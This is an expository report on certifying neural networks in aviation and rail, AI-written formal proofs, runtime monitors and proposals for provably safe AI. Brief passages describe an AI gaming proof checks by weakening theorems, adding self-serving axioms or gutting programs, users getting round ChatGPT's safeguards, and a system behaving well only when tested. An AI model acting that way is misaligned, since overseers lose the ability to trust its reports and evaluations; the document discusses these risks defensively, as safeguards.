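| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a cockpit program that organises information and compares options for the crew. Its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions. The program therefore looks like Level 1. The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2. A concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

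EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The failure on the Cambrian line illustrates why, because the signallers' check depended on the same failed thread as the function they were checking.

The main technical idea is learning assurance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe it as the actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed neural networks for aircraft. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) draws them as a W instead of the V that engineers use for conventional development. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the steps would be roughly:

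1. Engineers write the network's requirements and define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it must work.
2. They collect, label and check images that represent those conditions.
3. They choose a model and a training method, and train the network.
4. They verify the trained network, including on images they did not use for training.
5. They convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft.
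6. They verify the converted network and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. They independently check the data and the learning process, then confirm that the network meets its requirements.

The first dip of the W covers the data and training, and the second implementation. Checking twice is sensible because the conversion in step 5 may round the weights and change the network's outputs.

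The operational design domain serves partly as a specification. If it includes snow-covered runways but none of the images shows snow, the engineers should notice the gap in step 2. But if nobody thought of snow when writing the domain, they will not notice that the images lack it. Formal requirements can have the same kind of omission.

None of this is binding yet. Ryan reports that comments on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but had not issued it by September. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling.

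### The aviation standard stops at Level C

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Developers would use it alongside DO-178C, which would still cover the conventional software.

The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also applies only up to Level C, so developers cannot use it for a network that the safety assessment assigns to Level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

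A statistical argument also supports the limit. The committee judges the safety of machine learning by whether it meets performance thresholds with an acceptable error rate. For major failures, which correspond to Level C, the usual target is at most one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule for failure-free testing, demonstrating that rate takes about 460,000 hours, which a developer might accumulate with realistic simulators or a large fleet. The target for catastrophic failures, which correspond to Level A, is 10,000 times stricter, so measured performance could not justify using a network at that level.

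The limit also gives companies less commercial reason to prove anything about the network, because it excludes Level A, where proof can save the most testing.

Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

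### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA began to address machine learning around 2022. It has worked in the opposite order to EASA, preferring to learn from actual applications and settling the requirements for each one in documents called issue papers. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service.

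This could help a company with a strong proof, because the company would not have to wait for a general standard. But it would have to negotiate, as Airbus did before DO-333 existed, and a supplier with one product might not want to pay for that.

The FAA's research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a separate system monitors the AI during operation. The research ended in September 2024, so the report is a poor guide to what networks or verification tools could do by the time it was published.

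### Where formal methods come in

Proof has no firm place in any of these approaches:

| Text or authority | Position in late 2026 | Networks in safety functions | Formal methods for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Published, amendment in draft | Not recommended at SIL 1 to 4 | No recognised method |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Vote closed, not yet published | Classes I and II | Absent from the draft scope |
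| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Levels 1 and 2 | Possible evidence, not a set method |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Up to Level C | Absent from the committee's 2025 slides |
| FAA | Project by project | Depends on the application | Open to negotiation |

The entry for EASA is based on its concept paper for Levels 1 and 2, which is the basis for its rulemaking. Werner and colleagues note that this guidance sets objectives without specifying which tools or methods a developer must use. A developer could therefore offer either a proof or test results as evidence that a network is robust. Ordinary software was in a similar position under DO-178B, before DO-333 set out what a proof had to show.

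### Proving something about a network

CENELEC writes that engineers cannot supplement testing of trained software with static analysis. This claim is too strong, because a neural network consists of arithmetic that tools can analyse.

Suppose the two-neuron network must never output more than 2.5. The simplest way to check this is to calculate with ranges, as in abstract interpretation. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x + y lies between 0 and 2, and so does the first neuron. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two neurons' ranges gives an output between 0 and 3, which doesn't prove that the output stays within 2.5.

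The range is too wide because the first neuron reaches 2 only when x and y are both 1, while the second reaches 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0. The tool can deal with this by splitting the problem:

- If x is at least y, the output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at most 2.
- If x is less than y, the second neuron is 0 and the output is x + y, which is less than 2.

The proof therefore shows that the output never exceeds 2 for any possible input. This method is hard to scale because each neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so practical tools have to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

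It is much easier to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a single example input cannot change the output much. Suppose x is within 0.1 of 0.5, and y is within 0.1 of 0.2. Then x − y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so both neurons stay on and the proof doesn't need to split into cases. The ranges alone show that the output stays between 0.6 and 1.4.

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Like the rest of the ACAS X family, it takes its advice from tables calculated in advance. Werner and colleagues explain that these tables are hard to fit into certified avionics hardware, so researchers have tried compressing them into neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex to check 45 such networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. One property they checked was that the network would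 not advise that the aircraft was clear of conflict when an intruder was directly ahead and approaching. They proved some properties and found inputs that violated others.

ACAS Xu was an unusually good subject for formal verification because the table already defined the right answers and the network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. But compressing the table into a network introduces some errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid called a Safety Net that keeps the compressed data correct. A simple version could compare the network with every entry in the table and store the exceptions. If the table had a million entries and the network got 990,000 right, the aircraft would need to store only the other 10,000 alongside the network. This works because the table is finite. It would not work for a network that takes camera images as input, because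 no table covers every possible image.

In their 2023 report ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for learning assurance, using the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They considered whether the estimate stays stable under small changes in the sensor readings and whether it falls as signs of damage increase. Engineers can state both properties without knowing the correct lifetime for every set of readings, so these properties are useful when a full specification is impossible.

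VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, shows the trade-off between the size of a network and the strength of the property to be proved. By 2022 its test problems included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the property was local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to a particular picture. A proof of this does not cover other pictures. It also does not show that the answer is right, since a network can label a cow as clear track in every slightly altered version of a picture.

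Finally, a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer on the aircraft rounds its results. Developers would have to show that the property still holds after rounding and conversion, much as DO-333 requires them to show that it holds after compilation.

### A small proved monitor around an unproved network

Engineers can also prove a much simpler program that overrides the network, rather than proving the network itself. For example, a network might choose how fast a train should accelerate, while a monitor checks the request once a second and applies the brakes if the request is unsafe.

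Let v be the train's speed in metres per second and m the distance left before its limit. If the brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop. The monitor has to maintain this condition:

v²/2 ≤ m.

At 20 metres per second, the train needs 200 metres to stop. Suppose it has 225 metres left, and the network outputs a command to speed up by 0.5 metres per second over the next second. The train would travel 20.25 metres and reach 20.5 metres per second. It would then need 210.1 metres to stop but have only 204.75, so the monitor blocks the command and brakes. If the train had started with 240 metres left, it would have 219.75 metres afterwards, and the monitor would allow the command.

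The monitor allows a request only if the condition will still hold a second later, so the remaining step is to prove that braking is always safe. In one second of braking, the train travels v − 1/2 metres and its speed falls to v − 1. Its new stopping distance is:

(v − 1)²/2 = v²/2 − (v − 1/2).

The stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance travelled, so the condition still holds. (A train moving at less than 1 metre per second stops before the second is over, within the distance it already had.) If the condition is true at the start, the train never passes its limit. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for a network of any size.

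This design suits the existing standards. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, CENELEC recommends "safety bags", which are separate monitors that keep the main computer's actions safe even if they are not correct. If the monitor performs the safety function, the supplier can argue that the network needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which CENELEC does not advise against machine learning. Siemens used similar reasoning for the motors and ordinary brakes of its New York trains.

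Aviation's system-level guidance, ARP4754A, allows something similar. If a catastrophic accident would require two independent parts to fail, one can be Level A and the other as low as Level C, provided the lower-level part's failure alone would not be too severe. A Level C network with a Level A monitor could therefore stay within the limit in the draft ED-324. The demand for proof would then apply to the monitor, a small conventional program that DO-333 already covers.

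The guarantee covers only the property that the monitor checks. The monitor would not stop the network from braking so often that every train ran late, or from opening the doors between stations if the network also controlled them. The guarantee also depends on the brakes working as well as the model assumes, which they may not on wet leaves. An aircraft cannot stop in flight as a train can on the track, so its monitor needs another controller that can keep it flying and eventually land it, and that controller must also be verified.

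The monitor also needs a reliable source for the values of v and m. If a neural network looks for obstacles in camera images and misses a fallen tree on the track, the monitor will calculate a safe stopping distance to the wrong place. A radar could provide a check if it is independent of the camera and can detect the same obstacles. Without an independent source, the monitor would depend on the network it is supposed to check. Perception is therefore the hardest job to protect with a proved monitor, and also one of the jobs for which engineers most need machine learning.

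## Whether certifiers can accept proofs written by AI

Much of the cost of proof in aviation and rail has been skilled labour. Matra's engineers guided about 2,250 proofs by hand for Line 14, and checking Darlington's shutdown software took an estimated 35 person-years. AI can now write machine-checkable proofs about real software. A certifier could accept such a proof without trusting the AI, because a much simpler program can check it. People would still have to make sure the proof is about the right property and the right machine.

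### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner called Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project, OSS-Verify, turned existing tests into theorems. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random data to a library to see if it crashes. For each test, the process had four steps:

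1. A compiler combines the library and the test into one program for a RISC-V processor. It adds checks that turn errors such as invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of that statement in Rocq, a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
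4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement for Claude to prove.

The project covered 239 of these tests. Each proof establishes that the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed checks, for every input smaller than 64 MB. Some tests also check that a library can compress a file and recover the original, so their proofs establish that too. The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

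The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget. They would not have covered the server that failed on the Cambrian line, which had several threads. Claude also failed on some targets, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, which is elapsed time rather than labour. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's page had worked full time for four weeks, the labour would total 60 person-weeks, or a little over a person-year. Lim and colleagues contrast the project with seL4, an operating-system kernel that took about 20 person-years to verify. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel did what its specification required, which is much harder than ruling out crashes.

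Claude did prove some stronger properties. The Russian news site OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets its published specification (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

### How much labour AI could save

Faster proof speeds up only part of a project. On the Roissy airport shuttle, proof took about 27% of the effort, so eliminating that work entirely would have saved no more than that.

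Airbus has even less proof work left to automate. On its three products from 2020, only about 76 C functions (2.3%) needed interactive proof. On SHOLIS, the British helicopter system, proof took 7% of the effort and unit testing 25%, so a developer could save more by replacing those tests with proof than by making the proofs easier.

AI could make more difference where proof has so far taken too much work to attempt, such as for finished software that nobody designed for proof. It could also reduce the work of proving a program again after each change. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that a blockchain accepts only transactions whose senders can pay the fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Its developers have not measured how much of that work AI could now do, but they say they would not be surprised if it were more than 95%,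 which would leave about a day of human work.

### Why the author does not have to be trustworthy

Finding a proof can take insight and many failed attempts, but checking one requires only that each step follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, the proof that a train's monitor is safe relies on a formula for its stopping distance after a second of braking:

1. (v − 1)² = v² − 2v + 1
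2. (v − 1)²/2 = v²/2 − v + 1/2
3. (v − 1)²/2 = v²/2 − (v − 1/2)

If the first line said v² − 1, no rule of algebra would justify it, so the checker would reject the proof whether an AI or a professor had written it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore an especially good use of AI, because the checker rejects any false step a model invents and the model has to try again.

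The checker also greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, another language for formal proofs. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. At a hypothetical rate of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those lines in 130 hours, but would need 32,500 hours to read the proofs.

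An AI could still mislead a careless certifier by weakening the theorem it had to prove, or by adding an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that assumes the conclusion. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if Lean's checker verifies it against an already approved specification. A certifier should also get a list of every axiom the proof uses.

OSS-Verify had a related problem. Claude could edit the programs, so it could easily prove that a program never crashes by making it do nothing. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log for auditing.

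### Whether the specification is right

A checker cannot detect when a theorem differs from what the engineers meant to prove. Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that reads data in chunks. The library limits each request to the total length of the data, when the limit should be the length that remains. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The first request works, but the second should return only the remaining 24 bytes. Instead, the library tries to copy 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end.

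A fuzz test that reads only once will never trigger this bug. An AI could correctly prove that no input crashes the test, and the library would still be unsafe for an ordinary user. Lim and colleagues propose replacing such tests with programs that can make every permitted sequence of calls. They used AI to help write these programs for 29 libraries, then checked them manually. These programs are harder to verify than the fuzz tests because a proof has to cover sequences of any length.

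AI can also help write specifications, but their source matters. Several experiments use ACSL, the contract language for Frama-C, the tool Airbus adopted to replace Caveat. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) gave a large language model (LLM) a C program and an analysis report, and asked it to write ACSL describing what the program does. *AutoACSL* (2026) tested a similar approach on 604 C programs and used Frama-C to check whether each program met its generated specification.

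Deriving a contract from old code can help document it, but cannot show that the code is right. The faulty limiter described earlier returns its lower limit when a command is above the upper one. An AI that derives the contract from this code may write, "If x > hi, the result is lo." Frama-C would prove that the code meets this contract, but a command of 40 would still produce −30.

Letting AI write loop invariants is much safer than letting it write contracts. A loop invariant states what stays true on every pass through a loop, and a tool can check it because it is part of the proof. For example, if a loop finds the largest of ten sensor readings, the right invariant is that the stored value is the largest reading so far. If the AI wrote something false, such as that the stored value is always zero, Frama-C would fail to prove it. A person has to check contracts against the requirements,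 because contracts are part of the specification.

Even for annotations that a tool can check, AI has not always been the best choice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compared five ways of generating ACSL. The LLMs produced a broader range of annotations, but rule-based methods produced provable ones more reliably, especially for safety-related properties. The study appeared in February, eight months before Anthropic announced its results, so it may underestimate newer models.

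The projects with the strongest results took their specifications from sources other than the code they were checking. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), for example, used existing libraries of formal definitions to verify cryptographic code.

| Project | Software | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Verify | 123 open-source libraries | Existing fuzz tests |
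| AlphaProof Code | Signal's library | AI agent guided by people |
| Klaus and colleagues | Cryptographic code in Rust | Libraries of formal definitions |
| *AutoACSL* | 604 C programs | AI, from the code |

Tolmach and Klaus, two of these authors, work for a company that sells formal verification. In a later article, *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* similarly reports that writing the definitions and theorems people had to trust was harder than getting the proofs. Reviewers found the theorems much easier to check when the English and formal versions were side by side. Aviation developers could use the same layout for DO-333's check that a formal requirement means the same as the original.

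Engineers may also understand a specification less well if AI writes the proofs. King and colleagues thought the SHOLIS engineers found so many faults in the specification because proving it forced them to understand it. AI can find such faults too, and Succinct's experiment exposed a technical error in 30 pages of mathematics. But someone has to see the problem and decide what to do about it. An AI might also complete a proof by assuming that two conflicting route requests never arrive together, and a person who knows the control desk would have to decide whether that is true.

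### From the proof to the running program

In aviation, it has been expensive to show that what engineers prove about source code still holds after compilation, and AI may help. OSS-Verify avoids the problem by proving properties of the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. OpenNET reports that a typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Few companies would have paid people to write a proof that long.

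Researchers are doing this for other processors too. The Signal proofs cover code for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V. The project combines AI models with guidance from human experts. A supplier would need a model of the processor in its own train or aircraft, and evidence that the model is accurate.

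A proof that stops at the source code can leave bugs elsewhere undetected, as happened with a version of zlib that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing it and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs exposed no memory errors in the application code. Both of the bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. This is impressive evidence for the proofs, but they would not protect a train's passengers if the runtime crashed its computer.

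Proving the compiled program would bring the runtime's code into the proof but still leave gaps. OSS-Verify's theorems establish that a program finishes, but not that it finishes on time, which flight-control software must do. The models also omit abnormal hardware behaviour, such as radiation corrupting a stored value. Developers would still need timing analysis, protection against hardware faults and tests on the real computer.

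### Which tool needs qualification

If a checker verifies every proof, the AI that writes the proofs should not need qualification, because DO-178C requires qualification only for tools whose output goes unchecked. The checker would need to be qualified under DO-330. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa tried the same approach with the model checker Kind 2 producing the proofs.

This matters even more for AI. A supplier would struggle to describe everything an AI model might do, and the model's vendor may replace it within months. The checker can stay the same when the supplier changes models. It still depends on other components. For Rocq, Lim and colleagues list the compiler that built the checker, the operating system and the hardware. Running a second, independently written checker on a different computer would reduce the risk from faults in these components.

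| Possible mistake | Possible result | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False step in the AI's proof | The checker rejects the proof | Proof checker |
| Bug in the checker | It accepts a false proof | Qualification or a second checker |
| Wrong specification | Unsafe software passes | Review by people who know the system |
| False assumption | The proof does not apply in service | Review, tests and operating data |
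| Wrong processor model | The program behaves differently on the aircraft or train | Tests on the real hardware |

If an AI writes the program itself, and engineers review, test and prove the code as they would a colleague's, the AI should not need qualification, because they are verifying its output. If they skip some of those checks because they trust the AI, it counts as a code generator and falls under much stricter rules. Even with a proof, DO-333 still requires people to look for code that serves no requirement.

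In rail, a cautious assessor might apply EN 50716's "not recommended" grade for AI to an AI that only writes proofs. The planned amendment should prevent this. According to *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, it will state that the table containing that grade does not strictly apply to support tools. But the amendment will not change the technical requirements, so suppliers will probably have to justify AI-written proofs under the existing rules for tools.

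Machine-checkable proofs would also help authorities supervise suppliers better. Britain's Ministry of Defence did not inspect the SHOLIS proofs, but an authority that received a proof in Rocq or Lean could run the checker itself, and its experts could concentrate on the specification and assumptions. It would still need officials who can read a formal specification, and American aerospace engineers told Davis that officials needed more training to judge this kind of evidence.

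## Whether a rule requiring proof could make verified AI competitive

A company deploys verified AI only with a machine-checkable proof that its outputs or actions satisfy a stated specification. AI has made proofs cheaper to write, but that does not guarantee customers for verified AI, because its developers still compete with others who skip the proof. In aviation, the cost of meeting DO-178B gave Airbus a reason to look for cheaper evidence. A rule could do the same for some uses of AI.

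### How a rule changes the buyer's choice

A buyer gets some value from a system and has to pay for it. Someone also has to pay for evidence that the system is safe enough to use, and the buyer usually bears that cost in the end. The buyer will choose the verified system if its value, minus its cost and the cost of its evidence, is greater than the same sum for the unverified system. Rearranging this gives:

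(unverified evidence − verified evidence) > (unverified value − cost) − (verified value − cost)

The right-hand side is the unverified system's lead when no evidence is required. A safety rule mostly affects the left-hand side, either by making the unverified system's evidence more expensive or by barring the system, which has the same effect as an infinite evidence cost.

Suppose an electricity grid operator wants AI to balance supply and demand. These invented figures are in millions of pounds a year:

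| Option | Value | Cost | Evidence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified AI, no rule | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Verified AI | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unverified AI under the rule | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose that, before the cost of safety evidence, an unverified AI system is worth £8 million to an operator and a verified one is worth £5 million. The verified system is worth less because it refuses some safe actions that it cannot prove safe. Without a rule requiring evidence, the operator buys the unverified system. If a regulator demands evidence that costs £5 million for the unverified system and £1 million for the verified one, their net values fall to £3 million and £4 million, so the operator buys the verified system instead.

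The switch leaves the operator £3.5 million a year worse off, so the rule makes sense only if it protects other people. Suppose the unverified system has a 5% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs customers £100 million, and the verified system has a 1% chance. The expected annual losses are £5 million and £1 million. Subtracting these losses leaves the unverified system without the rule worth £2.5 million a year to society and the verified one worth £3 million.

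A law that made the operator compensate its customers would lead to the same choice without requiring proof, but only if the operator estimated the risk correctly and could pay. A company that would go bankrupt after one large accident has less reason to worry about the full cost.

### Ways round the rule

The operator may have other options:

| Option | Value | Cost | Evidence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
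| Unverified AI from abroad | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Unverified AI that only advises staff | 9 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Existing software without AI | 5.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |

All three beat verified AI at 4. A real grid operator probably could not use the foreign supplier, because its regulator controls what it connects to the grid. But a company that wants AI to plan deliveries or write reports can often rent a model from another country over the internet.

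The second option uses an exemption for AI that leaves decisions to people. If the staff approve whatever the AI suggests, the danger is much the same as before. The third option could be safe, but the rule would then have led the operator to give up on AI rather than buy verified AI.

Cheaper proof would reduce the incentive to avoid the rule. If AI-written proofs cut the verified system's cost from 3 to 2 and the cost of its evidence from 1 to 0.3, its net benefit would rise to 5.7. The system would then beat the existing software and the system that only advises staff, but not the foreign supplier. It would still have a lower net benefit than unregulated AI, but only because its value is lower, which cheaper proofs would not change.

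### The case for requiring guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards. They argue that AI systems at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, they say, developers should have to show that a system is safe, rather than leaving others to show that it is dangerous. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the co-authors, has also argued for software that carries proofs of its own safety.

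They propose building the guarantee from three parts, which the earlier example of a monitor for a train can illustrate:

- **A world model** describes how the system affects its surroundings. For the train, it covers speed, distance and braking.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, such as the train never passing its limit.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

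The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the proposal is broader than a demand for absolute proof.

Their main argument against relying on tests is that testers may miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. People also attack AI systems, so future inputs may be nothing like those tested. An advanced system might detect when it was being tested and behave well only then.

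Dalrymple and colleagues do accept some inferences from testing. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the usual rule for failure-free testing, a million miles supports this conclusion with only 63% confidence, and reaching 99% would take 4.6 million such miles.

They also expect proof to become cheaper over time, because developers could reuse specifications and tools. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost 300 units to create, and that verifying each new system then costs 10 units, compared with 40 for thorough testing. The two methods would cost the same after ten systems. After 30, testing would have cost 1,200 units and proof 600. RATP and Dassault made similar savings on later versions of their software, but their safety properties stayed much the same. If every new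 AI system needed a new world model, much of the saving would disappear.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want a more drastic rule. They compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it. They argue that such a rule would make AI companies invest in safety research, just as the FDA requirement gives drug companies a reason to pay for clinical trials. The comparison supports making developers show that their systems are safe before release, but it does not support requiring formal proof in particular, because clinical trials produce statistical evidence.

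To enforce the rule automatically, governments would require makers of powerful computer chips to build hardware that runs a program only with a proof that the program meets the safety standards. This could stop buyers from renting unverified AI abroad, but only if every country with advanced chips took part.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into this code, with proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this with a network trained to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but argues that it makes a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people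 across most tasks, easier to defend if the ban exempts AGI that comes with quantitative safety limits.

### Britain's research programme changes course

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out in 2024 to show that this approach could work. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to produce valuable AI applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped these applications would help build consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification.

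In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme plan as of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leader said they would probably have selected no teams for the training work, because they expected AI companies to develop many of the same abilities anyway.

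The programme will end in late 2027. Ammann hopes its tools will eventually help with jobs such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. For a grid operator choosing between a verified and an unverified system, ARIA is now trying to make the verified one cheaper, instead of relying on governments to make the unverified one more expensive. RATP did both for Line 14 by helping to pay for Atelier B and then requiring proof.

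### Proof and the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that engineers can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check for internal faults in the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

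This is a good reason to reject any promise that a proof will prevent all harm. But aviation and rail authorities accept a proof only as evidence about the software, and they ask for other evidence about the sensors, brakes and operating procedures. An AI rule could do the same. Dickson agrees that formal verification is useful for finding faults in code.

Dickson also objects that many of the worst dangers are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating it for years inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

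A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals involve narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesis machine can make certain known pathogens. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software rejects every order containing a sequence on an official list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want a system that could put a limit on the risk from any given sequence. That is much harder, because a dangerous new sequence would not be on the list.

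Dickson also points out that customers using an AI model over the internet cannot tell whether a proof describes the model they are using. Someone would have to inspect the company's systems continually, and Dickson doubted that leading AI companies would allow this. But in late 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had proposed giving such evaluators the kind of access employees have. They could check whether a proof matches the deployed system, although Anthropic did not introduce them for that purpose.

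Finally, Dickson expected AI to provide major help only once it reached superintelligence, which would be too late. AI has already made considerable progress on the proofs themselves, as the work on 123 software libraries shows. But Dickson had expected progress on proofs and thought modelling the world would be harder. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers claim too much for it.

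### Behaviour that nobody can specify

A general-purpose chatbot raises a harder problem than an aircraft's limiter function. Suppose a rule required a proof that the chatbot would never mislead anyone. As Dickson notes, even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context. Whether an answer is misleading may depend on who reads it and where they repeat it, so proving a property of the text alone would not be enough.

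Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications, or a range of possible ones weighted by probability. This could reduce the damage from a mistake in one specification, but someone would still have to choose which ones to include, and combining them would not help if they all left out the same danger.

Specifying one task is often easier than specifying everything a model can do. One proposed example is using a language model to translate a program from C into Rust. The specification is that both versions must behave the same way and that the Rust version must not contain certain security flaws. A regulator could require a proof for each translation without requiring proof that the model always gives good answers. The rule could cover safety-critical code and exempt other uses of the same model, such as writing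 poems.

### Models change faster than standards

A detailed standard for today's AI models could be obsolete before it is published. RTCA and EUROCAE took almost seven years to revise DO-178B. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

New laws can also be slow to take effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act, an American proposal, would give the government emergency powers to halt AI systems almost immediately. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and they consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

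One solution is to certify something that changes more slowly than the model. A railway could keep the same proved monitor while installing a new neural network to drive the train each month. For AI-written software, a regulator could approve the proof checker and the specification, then let companies use any model that produced acceptable proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest permission to operate that expires, so that a system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again by a set date.

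These solutions work only when there is a fixed property to check, so they would not help a regulator decide whether a new chatbot could give dangerous advice in a way nobody had considered.

### Small companies might not be able to comply

A proof requirement could protect large AI companies from competition. Suppose the specification, tools and assessment cost £20 million. A company with 1,000 customers would have to recover £20,000 from each, and a newcomer with 20 customers £1 million from each. The large company might therefore support the rule even if it did little for safety. Airbus had a similar advantage in using unit proof over smaller suppliers.

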